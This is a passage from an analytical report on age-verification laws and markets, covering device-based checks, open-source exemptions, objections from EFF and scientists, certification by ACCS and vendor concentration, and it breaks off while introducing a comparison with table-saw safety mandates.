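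If the association has described the system correctly, it is probably right that the system would struggle to meet Ofcom's robustness criterion. Ofcom welcomed Apple's measure, according to the association, but that isn't a ruling on Pornhub's duty. Apple's filter also covers the sites without age checks that Ofcom found children still reaching, which Pornhub's own checks cannot do. The filter may help a child whose only device is an iPhone more than another check on Pornhub would, but it doesn't protect a child browsing on a laptop.

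### The objection from companies that sell age checks

According to Lankford (2026), a Republican senator from Oklahoma, Pornhub wrote to US state lawmakers on 28 July 2026 urging them not to pass age verification laws. Lankford called the letter disgraceful. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026) came out two days later and appears to respond to the same letter.

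The association argues that device checks are useful as one layer but can't replace checks by the website. A phone's settings reflect who usually uses it, and a family may share it or leave it unlocked. It compares an age check to a fence on a building site, which belongs around the hole, not at the entrance. The association also objects that Aylo's plan would relieve the companies that profit from pornography of any duty to check. Moving the responsibility to three operating-system providers, it says, "creates a single point of failure, concentrated market power" and perhaps more opportunities to harvest data.

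The association's members sell age checks that would compete with those built into operating systems. If Apple, Google and Microsoft confirmed everyone's age for free, pornography sites would have little reason to pay anyone else. The association supports app-store laws, which leave its members' market in place, and opposes a device check that would exempt websites from checking age themselves. Still, it is right that a device check would concentrate the market, because the few companies that make most operating systems would become the only source of proof.

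The association's point about shared devices is weaker. It also promotes reusable proofs of age, and one stored on a shared phone has the same problem unless the site regularly checks who is using it. The layered approach would sometimes require users to prove their age to Apple and then again to a site, and they would then lose much of the privacy benefit that makes the device check attractive.

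Finn Mitra, a law student quoted by Biometric Update, argues that operating system providers already hold huge amounts of sensitive data, so relying on them makes a serious breach less likely than spreading the data among many little-known companies. Biometric Update, which covers the age-check industry, responds that independent tests and certification exist to show which small firms are competent. It also questions whether data is safer with Google than with Idemia, an established identity company.

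Mitra's argument is strongest for California, where the operating system needs only a birth date or age. In Texas and Utah, an app store may have to collect documents or other evidence of age from millions of people, and a breach of that data could be worse than a breach at any single pornography site.

California's Act also tries to limit the market power of operating system providers and app stores. They must place at least the same restrictions on their own apps as on other companies' apps, and they can't use data collected under the Act to compete with those companies. Antitrust law still applies in full. These rules address unfair treatment of rival apps, but they don't give anyone else a way to supply the age signal.

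### Small developers and open-source systems

These laws suit a company like Apple, which controls its operating system and has lawyers. The original California Act covered anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system, which on its face included volunteers who maintain versions of Linux. Many of these projects have no commercial owner, as TechRadar's *Linux backlash leads to California law change on age verification* notes, so it was unclear who would have to comply or pay a penalty. According to Gadget Review's *California’s Age Verification Hits A Speed Bump*, the developers of MidnightBSD, a small open-source system, threatened to ban Californians because they couldn't afford to comply.

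In May the Open Source Initiative (2026), the FreeBSD Foundation and two other groups warned that some of the US bills might not take open-source systems into account. California's legislature then exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. No member of either house voted against the final bill. Supporters of the law can fairly say that they listened, and that the duty now falls on companies able to comply with it.

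The exemption doesn't clearly cover everyone who works with open-source software. The Act's definition of an app store includes any public website that distributes other people's applications, so a volunteer-run software library may still have duties. A library that serves users of an exempt system would have no operating system provider to request the signal from.

Small commercial developers have a similar worry about Texas. Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law* (2025) describes them as caught between app stores and social media giants, and reports critics' concern that the law could apply whenever Amazon's Kindle sells a book or Microsoft's Xbox sells a game. Supporters can point to the protections for developers. According to JD Supra's *An App Developer's Guide to App Store Age-Assurance Laws*, developers in Texas, Utah and Louisiana aren't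 liable if they rely in good faith on the store's age information, use "widely adopted industry standards" to rate their apps and otherwise comply with the law. For a two-person company, using Apple's age information is probably much cheaper than paying for its own age checks.

Users of exempt systems could still lose out if the signal becomes the normal way to prove adulthood. If a Linux laptop sent no signal, a service would have to treat the user as a child, ask for a document, or refuse access. California's exemption protects the system's developers from penalties, but it doesn't require services to accept another proof of age from its users.

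## The case against compulsory age-check standards

Baroness Kidron, Ofcom, the European Commission and Aylo disagree about who should check ages and how, but they all accept that somebody should. In its *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, opposes every compulsory age check, whether by passport, face scan or credit card. The EFF also opposes laws that don't mention age checks but punish platforms for showing certain material to minors, because a platform can't obey them without finding out which users are minors.

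EFF would oppose compulsory age checks even under a better technical standard. It argues that no available technology is fully private, fully accurate and usable by everyone, and that even zero-knowledge proofs can't fix a law with the wrong aim. It wants Congress to pass a strong general privacy law instead.

In a joint statement on age assurance, security and privacy researchers asked governments to suspend age checks until there is solid evidence about whether they are feasible and what effects they have. According to TechRadar's *The price to pay* (2026), more than 370 scientists had signed by 2 March 2026, and the total soon passed 400.

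*Age Verification Architecture* (Knodel, Scalone and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining why a good standard could do harm. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing and expires in January 2027, and its recommendations section is still empty. One of the four authors works for Vodafone, a network operator, and another for Qoria, which sells parental-control software. These ties are relevant because the draft describes filtering by networks and families favorably.

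Together, the three texts supply an argument that gets stronger as age checks get better.

### Everyone has to pass the check

A site can't exclude minors without checking adults too, so a restriction on minors means age checks for all users. Supporters often compare this with showing ID to buy alcohol. EFF replies that a shop checks only the customers who want a particular product, while laws on social media and app stores are more like a convenience store that checks everyone at the door, whatever they came to buy.

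Age checks may also be hard to remove. In October 2025 two internet standards bodies held the workshop at which Aylo proposed device checks. People from EFF, Ofcom, Yoti and AVPA, the vendors' trade body, also attended. Nottingham and Thomson (2026), in *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access*, record a worry among several participants that some designs become more expensive to replace once they are widespread. Sites build their systems around an outside verification service, and users come to expect age checks. The report collects opinions and doesn't claim a consensus. Britain did drop one scheme, Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act, but before the checks took effect.

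### A good standard makes the next check cheap

Legislators who want more age checks have to overcome opposition from those who would pay for them. Suppose a state wants to require age checks for anti-ageing cream, which 10,000 small online shops sell. If each shop has to spend $5,000 on finding and connecting a vendor, the bill costs them $50 million in total and they will fight it. If most customers already carry a proof of age in a standard format, each shop might spend only $100 on accepting it, for a total of $1 million. Most of the opposition would then disappear, even though the reasons for checking are no better than before.

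Inconvenience to users has the same effect. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 1,635 people responded to different age checks in front of R-rated material. With a checkbox, 99% completed the check, but only 23% to 27% did with methods that required government ID. Customers who really want something would probably persist more than people in an experiment. Still, a business that expects to lose even a quarter of its customers has a reason to lobby against a bill, which it would not have if customers only had to tap a phone once.

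Some companies are already working on single-tap age checks. Bloomberg Government reports that Meta, Discord, Snap and several identity firms have joined the OpenAge Initiative, which backs "age keys". A user would prove their age once and receive a credential that works on other services. This would be convenient for users, but it would also remove much of the burden that would otherwise discourage further age-check laws.

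Knodel and colleagues acknowledge that common systems across sites, devices and networks could make compliance cheaper. They add that this is a drawback for anyone who considers age gates a form of censorship, or if the systems later check other attributes. They don't list the attributes, but a credential format that can record "over 18" could also record citizenship or place of residence. Location checks are already partly in place, because a service has to know where a visitor is to tell which age law applies.

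Legislators have clearly extended age checks, but it is harder to show that cheap technology was the cause. Ben Robbins, who sponsored Alabama's age-check law for pornography sites, originally wanted to restrict social media in the same bill. Route Fifty's *Alabama House bills would limit social media access for minors* (2025) reports that he expected resistance and chose to take "first one bite at it through pornography". EFF treats the remark as an admission of a deliberate strategy. It is good evidence about the politics but weak evidence about the effect of standards, because Robbins wanted both restrictions before either system existed.

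EFF also points to bills from early 2025 that would have required age checks for some skin creams in California, dating services in New York and diet pills in Washington State. Many bills never pass, so these are better evidence that some legislators want to extend age checks than that the requirements have been extended.

Britain is a better example, because the government announced its under-16 social media ban less than a year after checks on pornography sites with user posts became compulsory, and Ofcom assessed methods for the new limit within months. This speed is an argument for open rules, but these critics see it as a danger because a regulator that already has methods, vendors and test criteria can quickly apply them to a new age limit.

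A legislature could ban the use of age credentials for any purpose outside a short list. That would help while it lasted, but a later legislature could lengthen the list in a single vote, and the existing system would already be able to support the added uses.

### Firms with a reason to want more checks

According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), commercial services will probably play a major role in any age-check system, because most of the methods take expertise to run well. A company that charges for each check earns more whenever a legislature requires checks on a new category of site. It may lobby for such laws without bad motives, and legislators will ask its staff for advice because they know the subject. Knodel and colleagues also warn that certification and standards schemes are open to capture when industry dominates the committees.

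The argument that vendors gain from each new age-check law depends on how they charge. A company gains little from the next law if users can reuse its credential everywhere for free, but it earns more with every new law if it charges sites each time they accept the credential. Vendors may gain nothing from a free public app like the EU's, but the government can then extend a system it already runs.

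### Market power as a separate complaint

EFF's objections about privacy and speech would apply even if hundreds of companies competed to offer age checks. About 15 million adult US citizens have no driving licence, and 2.6 million have no government photo ID at all. Whistleblowers and people hiding from abusers need to read and post without giving a name. Age-check providers have leaked users' documents.

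The objections about market power would apply even if every age check were perfectly private. They concern the markets for online platforms and for age checks.

EFF's main example of the effect on platforms is Mississippi's H.B. 1126, which took effect in the summer of 2025. Bluesky, a social network, blocked everyone in the state because the law would have made it check every user there. Dreamwidth, a small site for journals and creative writing, did the same about a week later. It said that a single $10,000 fine would be hard on it, and that the state could fine it per user and per incident. Violations involving 100 users could therefore cost $1 million. Google and Meta can afford to build a compliance system and survive some fines, so EFF argues that users of smaller sites will move to the companies the laws were meant to restrain.

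The example supports a narrower conclusion than EFF draws from it. In September 2025 Bluesky started checking ages in South Dakota and Wyoming while still blocking Mississippi, so the terms of a law evidently matter as well as whether one exists. EFF's British example is weaker. The Hamster Forum, a message board for hamster owners, announced in March 2025 that the Online Safety Act would force it to close, and directed its members to Instagram. But the Act's duties to protect children on such services didn't start until July, so its other duties probably had more to do with the decision.

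This complaint also conflicts with the one about extension. A cheap common standard would help a site like Dreamwidth comply, and so weaken the advantage of the largest platforms. It would also make the next mandate easier to pass. EFF avoids this trade-off by opposing the mandate itself, but a critic who only wants better standards has to accept more of one harm to reduce the other.

On the market for age checks, Knodel and colleagues share AVPA's worry about concentration in operating systems, and add that the few companies in charge could then control access on grounds other than age. They also fear that outside vendors will lock sites in and sell data. They cite *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), a study of age checks on the web under the laws of 25 US states, which found that a few providers account for most of the deployments observed. At least one leading provider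 collected ID scans, selfies and payment data, and shared information with companies the site had not hired.

### The industry's reply to the scientists

AVPA (2026) answered the joint statement on 3 March 2026, accusing the scientists of judging age assurance by its worst implementations, in which a central company holds everyone's identity documents. Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* reports that the industry side wants independent testing, audits, certification and limits on data, and doesn't want lawmakers to prescribe particular technologies.

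The scientists had warned that predators would get past the checks into spaces meant for children, where everybody would wrongly trust everybody else. AVPA replies that age checks should be one layer among several, alongside moderation, detection of suspicious behaviour, parental controls and reporting. That is a sensible answer to the worry about false confidence. But AVPA also calls keeping adults out of children's spaces the more important use of age checks, and that use needs a different kind of check. Requiring proof that users are over 18 keeps children out of a pornography site, but keeping adults out of a children's chat room requires children to prove that they are children, and many have no suitable document. AVPA's preferred use would therefore extend age checks to the children whom the first laws simply turned away.

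The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) disputes the claim that effective checks need a worldwide system of government IDs. It says a site can accept a reusable token that contains only an age attribute. A "double-blind" design would add something like France's double anonymity. AVPA cites mobile driving licences as proof that decentralised credentials already work.

Knodel and colleagues agree that such techniques disclose much less than an ordinary document. Some workshop participants were more doubtful, calling the techniques relatively untested and noting that they don't prevent censorship. AVPA answers the privacy objection well if vendors build what it describes, but it doesn't answer the objection that age checks will be extended, because a private, reusable token makes the next check easier to add.

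**Dependence on phone makers.** AVPA is right that private age checks don't inherently depend on the big phone manufacturers, because developers can use wallets that run in a browser, web apps, or passkeys (cryptographic login keys that replace passwords). But Apple and Google also make the most popular phone browsers and store many people's passkeys. A browser wallet that doesn't use a phone's protected chip also makes it easier to copy a token and give it to a friend, which is why the EU app's developers insisted on hardware. Regular re-checking, which AVPA suggests, would probably reduce sharing, but it would mean more checks for users and more business for AVPA's members.

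### Questions of fact and questions of principle

Researchers could settle several of the remaining disputes, at least in part, by collecting better data.

| Dispute | The scientists' claim, as AVPA summarises it | AVPA's reply | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | VPNs, borrowed credentials and deepfakes make checks ineffective | Checks only have to reduce harm, and sites can detect evasion without a ban on VPNs | Minors' actual use before and after checks begin |
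| Fringe sites | Users will move to unregulated sites | In Australia, interest in alternatives rose only temporarily | Traffic and surveys over several years |
| Exclusion | Digital credentials and smartphones will shut out older people and migrants | Services can offer several methods, including face scans that need no smartphone | The share of adults who fail every method on offer |
| Benefit | Too little evidence shows that restricting access improves wellbeing | Many studies link early exposure to harm | Comparisons of children with and without the restrictions |

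On the last row, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. AVPA's studies concern the harm that pornography or grooming does to children, while the scientists ask whether restricting access makes children better off. A restriction can fail even if the harm is real, for instance because children find the same material elsewhere.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Briefing Slides* (2026) rate physical IDs as highly accurate, but note that many adults don't have one in places where IDs aren't compulsory, and that fake or borrowed documents are hard to spot remotely. Offering more methods helps adults without ID, but also gives people more ways to cheat.

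The scientists want governments to wait for evidence. AVPA invokes the precautionary principle to argue the opposite, saying that children remain exposed to harm in the meantime. Both start from the same uncertainty but disagree about whether the state needs good evidence before it makes every adult prove their age, and data will not settle that question.

The scientists' demand for evidence suggests that many of them might accept an age check that made no errors, leaked nothing and worked for everyone. EFF would still object, because adults would need permission to reach lawful speech. AVPA regards age checks as an extension of controls that the internet already has, such as those against fraud and child abuse images. The scientists also appeal to the end-to-end principle, the idea that the network should carry data and leave other functions to the devices at its edges. AVPA dismisses this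 principle as an engineering rule of thumb with no constitutional force.

Privacy groups are divided on the same question. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two allies complained that the US Federal Trade Commission's new policy "sets a weak federal floor" for the handling of age-check data. EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026) asks for stronger standards, so these groups accept age checks and want to make them safer. The Open Rights Group campaigns for compulsory certification, but in May it also published the *UK joint statement against age gates* (2026).

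In the US, part of this argument now depends on how broadly *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* applies. EFF (2026) interprets the decision as covering only material that states may lawfully keep from minors, and predicts that courts will keep striking down age gates on speech that is legal for both adults and minors. The Fifth Circuit, however, has let Texas enforce its app-store law, which covers apps of every kind, while the appeal continues.

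## Whether legal standards concentrate the market for age checks

Critics of compulsory age checks fear that a few companies will end up controlling the market. The risk depends partly on how a law uses technical standards. A standard can entrench a vendor or method, making it hard to replace even when a better one comes along. But a standard can also help a new company win customers by giving it a way to prove that its product works.

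### How a standard can keep competitors out

A law favours particular vendors most openly when it names a method. US statutes that list government ID, for example, favour companies that scan documents. A certification test can also favour a method without naming it. Face scans are fairly simple to test, because a tester can sit 300 volunteers in front of a camera and count the mistakes. Email checks are harder to test because the volunteers need addresses they have used normally for years. If certification depends on a studio test, companies that sell face scans will probably get certified more easily.

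Certification also favours large vendors, because its cost hardly depends on how many checks a vendor sells. ACCS's *ISO/IEC 27566-1 Audit Effort Calculator* estimates the auditor's time from factors such as the number of components in the system, the level of effectiveness the vendor wants and the countries where it operates, but not from the number of users.

In a hypothetical market where certification and the testing behind it cost every vendor £50,000 a year, a vendor that carries out 10 million checks a year would spend half a penny per check, while one that carries out 100,000 would spend 50 pence.

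Services in Ofcom's sample paid outside vendors a median of about 6 pence per check, and every service's average was below 30 pence. At the median price, the large vendor in the example would spend about a twelfth of its income on certification, while the small one would spend more than eight times its income. The small vendor would need 5 million checks a year to bring its certification cost down to a penny per check.

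An ACCS certificate may cost well under £50,000. The parts of the audit that every applicant needs take less than two days of the auditor's time, though each component and country adds more. Testing can cost much more, especially under a rule with strict error limits. To be 95% sure that a method met New York's 0.1% limit for children aged seven or under, a tester would need to try it on about 3,000 of them and find that it wrongly passed none. A tester who accepted less certainty could use fewer, but a small vendor would still need as many children as a large one.

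ACCS cuts audit time by 80% for each component that an accredited body has already certified. This helps a start-up that builds its service from certified parts. However, the start-up has to buy those parts from companies that already have certificates, so the discount also strengthens those companies' position.

Sites have fixed costs as well. Most of the companies that told Ofcom what it cost to set up an outside vendor's checks gave figures in the tens of thousands of pounds. Five reported no set-up cost, typically because they already worked with the vendor or had introduced checks in another country. A vendor already connected to a site therefore has an advantage over a rival with a slightly better product. This advantage is limited, because services that offered several methods often bought them from more than one vendor.

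Companies can also gain by helping to write a standard. A company on the drafting committee learns early what the test will require, and can argue for definitions that suit its product. A seat is more valuable to a company with patents on what the standard requires. While Rambus, a chip designer, sat on a committee that wrote standards for computer memory in the 1990s, it pursued patents that covered those standards, and it later demanded royalties from manufacturers. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deceived the committee, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008.

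ISO and IEC ask patent holders to declare whether they will license their inventions on reasonable terms, and won't write a standard that depends on a patent whose owner refuses. The age assurance standard describes characteristics rather than techniques, so it gives patent holders little to exploit. A law that required one particular liveness test, or one form of zero-knowledge proof, would give them much more.

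### How a standard can let newcomers in

A site's managers usually can't tell whether an age check works, so without a certificate the safe choice is a vendor they have heard of. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 sites are each considering an unknown vendor, and that testing its product properly would cost each site £10,000. Together they would spend £200,000 to learn the same thing. In practice, most of them won't test it and will buy from a well-known company. If one £50,000 certificate can answer the question for all 20 sites, the unknown vendor has a better chance of being chosen.

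A certificate would help most where the law gave it some weight. A lawyer who fears that a court will reject an unusual method has good reason to recommend ID scanning. If the law presumed that a certified product was good enough, the lawyer would have less reason to object to a new method, and the site could choose on price and convenience.

Smaller vendors advertise their certificates. According to Biometric Update's *Gataca boosts age assurance pitch with certification to ISO standard by ACCS*, Gataca, a Madrid company, passed an assessment based on the ISO/IEC standard for a product that lets people prove their age from a digital wallet. Biometric Update's *Veratad among first certified to ISO 27566 age assurance standard* (2026) quotes the American company's chief executive calling its certificate "a meaningful milestone". But these announcements don't show that the certificates have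 won any customers. And because the ISO/IEC standard sets no pass mark, a certificate gives a buyer little information about how many 17-year-olds get through.

A certificate also stops helping a newcomer stand out when every established competitor has one. AVPA's *Conformity Assessments* announces that, by the end of 2026, full members that offer age assurance must hold certification from ACCS or from an equivalent scheme that AVPA's executive approves. The rule should remove some poor products from the association's membership, but it adds to a small vendor's cost of entering the market.

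### What pornography sites in four countries use

The best figures on the European market come from Lavermicocca and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano. They started with the 100 most visited adult sites in each of the UK, France, Germany and Italy, based on November 2025 traffic. Removing duplicates, marketplaces, dating services and aggregators left 154 sites. They opened each site as a visitor from each of the four countries would see it, and recorded whether it checked ages, which methods it offered and which company supplied them.

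They found 15 outside providers, and gave each one a code instead of naming it when they reported the results.

| | UK | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that checked age, out of 154 | 69 | 38 | 7 | 4 |
| Outside providers in use | 13 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Checking sites that used provider VP4 | 31 | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Checking sites that used provider VP1 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Kinds of method on offer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

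(The British share looks lower than Ofcom's because the 154 include sites that are popular only in the other countries.)

VP4 and VP1 each appear on about three-quarters of the French sites that check ages and about half of the British ones. VP3 ranks third in both countries. If each provider is counted once per site, these three companies make up 88% of provider appearances in France and 68% in the UK. VP4 supplies every site that checks ages in Germany and Italy.

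These figures count the sites that offer each provider, not the checks each provider performs. Many sites offer more than one provider, with an average of about two in both countries, so a provider that appears on 30 sites might handle most of their checks or hardly any. Gataca and Veratad are both among the 15, but the codes make it impossible to tell whether either has a large share or a single customer.

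Ofcom's test leaves sites more freedom than Arcom's benchmark, yet the same three companies lead the market in both Britain and France. Germany, which has a list of approved systems, and Italy have the most concentrated markets. On this evidence, neither flexible rules nor prescriptive ones prevent concentration.

The British market is somewhat less concentrated than the French one, and its sites offer a wider variety of age checks. Of the 69 British sites, 28 accepted credit cards and five used text messages. No French site offered either, even though Arcom allowed credit cards as a stopgap. Four French sites accepted tickets that people buy in a shop after showing ID. Face scans were the most common method in both countries, used on 60 of the 69 British sites and 36 of the 38 French ones.

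Ofcom's longer list probably contributed to the variety in Britain, but the survey can't separate the effect of the law's wording from other differences between the countries. Britain had far more sites that checked ages, so a rare method or a small provider was more likely to appear there. Its regulator was also actively fining companies, while Italy's rules were only starting to apply in November 2025. The German figures cover just seven sites and mostly reflect how few of the big foreign sites obey the law, so they provide little information about the vendors that the KJM has approved.

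The sites' owners may matter more than any of these rules. A company that runs the same website in several countries can use one provider wherever a law requires age checks. Lavermicocca and colleagues think such choices played an important role. They also saw some sites using procedures that seemed to conflict with local rules, such as letting users create accounts where this is restricted. This suggests that providers sell much the same product everywhere.

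Privacy-protecting designs seem to spread between countries in the same way. Of the 38 French sites, 29 claimed to offer double anonymity, which Arcom requires. British rules don't require it, but 40 of the 69 British sites made the same claim. A demanding rule in one country may therefore improve what vendors sell in another, though users can't easily verify the claims.

American evidence also makes it hard to blame technical standards for concentration. Minocha and colleagues found that a few providers dominate in the US too, though most of the state laws they studied don't require conformity with any technical standard. Vague laws may themselves concentrate the market. Rick Song of Persona told Bloomberg Government that, with so much uncertainty, his company recommends being able to "cover every region differently". A site with visitors in 25 states will want a vendor that keeps up with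 25 sets of rules, and keeping up is another fixed cost that a large vendor can spread over more customers.

The leading vendors can still lose business. Discord, the chat service, stopped working with Persona after users objected that Persona's age checks sent their data off the device. Persona said it had deleted the data immediately. A large platform can change vendors when it has a strong reason to, but a small site with one engineer may not be able to switch as easily.

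To find out whether a standard itself concentrates a market, a researcher would need to know how many checks each vendor carries out in one jurisdiction before and after it adopts the standard. New York could provide a useful test after its certification requirement takes effect on 25 January 2027, if the state collects and publishes these counts and the courts let the rules stand.

### One certifier with many roles

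Vendors compete for sites' business, but they have little choice of certifier. Tony Allen, who runs the certifier ACCS, co-wrote the ISO/IEC standard that it certifies against, according to Biometric Update. He also directed the Australian trial of age-assurance technology. According to his profile on the trial's website, he is the technical editor of the whole ISO/IEC series on age assurance, chairs BSI's committee on the subject and a UK government expert panel on age restrictions, and was an expert witness in the *Paxton* case.

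British regulators have relied on the same people for research. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* (Allen, McColl and colleagues, 2023), written for Ofcom and the ICO, assessed the capabilities of the various methods.

Competition between standards has so far not led to competition between certifiers, so a government that preferred another standard would still encounter ACCS. Biometric Update reports that IEEE chose ACCS to run the certification programme for the rival standard. ACCS also offers services for Canada's national standard.

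Two companies run the scheme. ACCS's *About the Scheme*, a page from November 2026, describes ACCS as a not-for-profit company that owns the scheme and its registry. AVID Certification Services carries out the audits and issues the certificates. ACCS says that AVID decides independently and that ACCS receives no fee from certification.

But the two companies are closely connected. They share an address in Stockport. Endole's *Avid Certification Services Limited*, a copy of company-register data from February 2026, lists Allen as AVID's director. It also lists Allen and Nicholas Bate as the people with significant control of AVID, which usually means that each has more than a quarter of the shares or votes. ACCS's website gave Allen as its chief executive and Nick Bate as its chairman. In May 2026 ACCS still described itself as funded mainly by certification fees, so the arrangement it described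 in November may be new.

ACCS addresses questions about its independence in *Guaranteed independence & impartiality*. It says that it doesn't sell age checks and promises that its staff won't advise the companies they assess. People who have worked for any of the scheme's clients in the previous two years may not review or decide on a certificate. A panel reviews the scheme's register of risks to its impartiality. UKAS, the national accreditation service, confirms in its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) that it has found AVID competent to certify age assurance systems. A vendor that AVID turns down can appeal to people outside the scheme.

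These are serious safeguards against favouring one client over another, and nothing about the company structure shows that AVID has ever done so. However, under ACCS's *General Scheme Rules* (2026), the impartiality panel consists of the scheme's chief executive and at least two independent members, so Allen helps review the impartiality of a scheme he runs. Rules about clients also don't address any certifier's interest in more laws requiring certification. A person who helps write the standard, advises governments about it and runs the company that certifies against it will gain if governments make it compulsory, even if all of his advice is good.

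Few other people have Allen's expertise, though, and national standards bodies voted on the text. The main danger is that a regulator who wants a second opinion has few people to ask.

A certifier's own numbers also matter when the standard has none. ACCS's 2026 rules give higher figures than its 2025 scheme for the same labels: 99% instead of 95% for "Highly Effective", 95% instead of 90% for "Effective", and 99.9% instead of 99% for "Strict". A product that is 97% accurate would qualify as "Highly Effective" under the 2025 scheme but only as "Effective" under the 2026 rules. ACCS may have raised its requirements, or the two documents may apply to different things. If a law required ACCS certification as "Highly Effective" without specifying an edition, a private company could change which products were lawful.

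Other certifiers can enter the market, at least in principle. ACCS's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems Components* (2025) allows any properly accredited body to certify against it. ACCS's *How to get certified under the Age Check Certification Scheme* invites applications and tells vendors that ACCS recognises all approved certifiers equally. McConvey's *ACCS publishes conformity assessment requirements for age assurance standard* (2026) reported in September that ACCS had set out how to audit a product against the ISO/IEC text, which should make it easier for other bodies to do the same work. National accreditation services recognise one another's decisions, so a new certifier could be based abroad.

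In November, ACCS called AVID the scheme's "founding" certifier and mentioned others only as future certifiers. The ICO's *Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS)*, an entry in its register of data protection schemes, also names AVID as the accredited certifier. The nearest alternatives do somewhat different jobs. Germany's KJM applies only its own criteria. BSI would be a natural rival because it already sells certification in other fields. Laboratories such as iBeta, in Colorado, test whether a face scan can detect a fake, which is only one part of an age check.

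Certification capacity could soon become a problem. AVID had 12 employees at the end of 2024. AVPA's members have to be certified by the end of December, and New York's annual certification requirement begins in January. If most vendors turn to AVID, those certified first will be able to sell to New York platforms before the others, regardless of whose product is better. A legislature that makes certification compulsory should probably first make sure that at least two or three bodies are ready to provide it.

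### AgeID and OpenAge

A company can also dominate age checks because users already have its credential. This was a concern in Britain well before the Online Safety Act. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, under which the British Board of Film Classification was to be the regulator, required commercial pornography sites to make sure that under-18s couldn't normally see their material. Like the later Act, it didn't specify how sites should do this.

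MindGeek, the company now called Aylo, owned Pornhub, YouPorn and RedTube. It developed AgeID for its own sites and planned to offer it to others. A user would create an account with an email address and password, then prove their age once through an outside checker, for instance with a credit card or passport. The same login would then work on every site that had joined.

The Open Rights Group and some small pornography producers warned that this would make MindGeek the gatekeeper for the whole industry. Pornhub was so popular that millions of adults would probably have had an AgeID account soon after the law took effect. A small site would then have had to either pay its biggest competitor or send visitors through a separate check that many of them would abandon. The critics also feared that one company could see which sites people visited.

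MindGeek replied that it would not store users' identity documents and would keep only a scrambled version of their login details. This reduced the risk from a leak but not the company's market power. The Board also introduced a privacy certificate for age-check companies, but it was voluntary.

The critics' claims were never tested in Britain. The government had planned to start enforcement on 15 July 2019, but that June the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, told Parliament that officials had failed to notify the European Commission of the Board's guidance, as EU rules on technical standards required. In October his successor, Nicky Morgan, announced that the government would not bring Part 3 into force and would instead protect children through wider legislation on online harms, which eventually became the Online Safety Act.

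Several smaller age-check companies had built products for a market that no longer existed, and four of them went to court in 2020 to recover about £3 million. Cancelling a mandate can therefore concentrate a market too, because MindGeek could write off AgeID and keep earning money from pornography, while companies that sold only age checks had no other product to rely on.

Aylo, the company that the critics feared, didn't take over the British market when age checks became compulsory. AgeID isn't among the 15 providers that Lavermicocca and colleagues found, and Aylo now wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to check ages instead. The critics' worry was partly justified, though, because investigators have since found an age-check provider under the same corporate control as pornography sites.

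The OpenAge Initiative's age keys have revived the idea of a single pass, this time for the internet in general. The initiative's members include Meta, Discord and Snap, which need age checks, and companies that carry them out, such as Socure, Incode and Persona.

A reusable credential gets more valuable as more people use it. Suppose that 30% of a site's visitors have one company's key and 3% have another's, and that the site would otherwise pay the median 6 pence for each of a million checks a year. Accepting the first key would save £18,000, while accepting the second would save £1,800. If connecting each key costs £5,000, the site will accept the first and ignore the second, even if the second is more private. People will then have less reason to get the second key, and its share will shrink further. (Apart from the 6 pence, these figures are invented.)

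OpenAge's large platforms could give its keys an early lead of this kind. But several competing vendors belong to the initiative, so it is less likely than AgeID to leave one company in charge. Its effect on concentration depends largely on the terms it offers outside vendors and on whether anyone has to pay when a site accepts a key.

Laws can increase the advantage without mentioning credentials. Bloomberg Government notes that more laws, such as Tennessee's, now require repeated checks. People soon tire of repeated face scans, so these laws push sites towards whichever reusable key most of their visitors already have.

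Regulators haven't yet approved a widely recognised standard for these credentials. Julie Dawson of Yoti, which competes with several OpenAge members, told Bloomberg Government that this could make adoption difficult. Biometric Update's *ACCS says reusable age check systems must establish provenance* reports Allen's argument that the brand behind a token, whether Apple, Google, Meta or OpenAge, doesn't show that the original check was highly effective. He thinks a site that receives only "18+" should have "zero confidence" in it.

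Allen's rule would help smaller issuers. If issuers had to state in every token how they checked the person's age, a site could compare an unknown company's token with Meta's on the quality of the check. Certifiers would also get more work, since somebody would have to confirm that the statements were true.

Even a good common format wouldn't make sites accept every credential that used it. A British site could follow the format and still accept only one company's key. If Parliament adopted the Open Rights Group's proposal to let users choose their own certified tool, sites could no longer do this, and the company with the most popular key would lose most of its advantage.

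## What happened with other mandated safety technologies

Most age-check laws are only a few years old, so it is too early to tell whether they will entrench particular vendors. Governments have been trying to mandate other safety technologies for much longer. The four cases below are finger-detecting table saws, a chip for blocking television programmes, German web filters and software that finds images of child abuse. In each case, people worried about who would control the technology or choose the product.

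### Table saws

About 30,000 Americans a year go to emergency departments after touching a table saw blade. Stephen Gass invented a system that runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal and triggers a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds.

According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, Gass spent several years trying to license the system to saw makers, without success. He and some colleagues then founded SawStop and began making saws themselves. They also petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of household products, to require such protection on every table saw.

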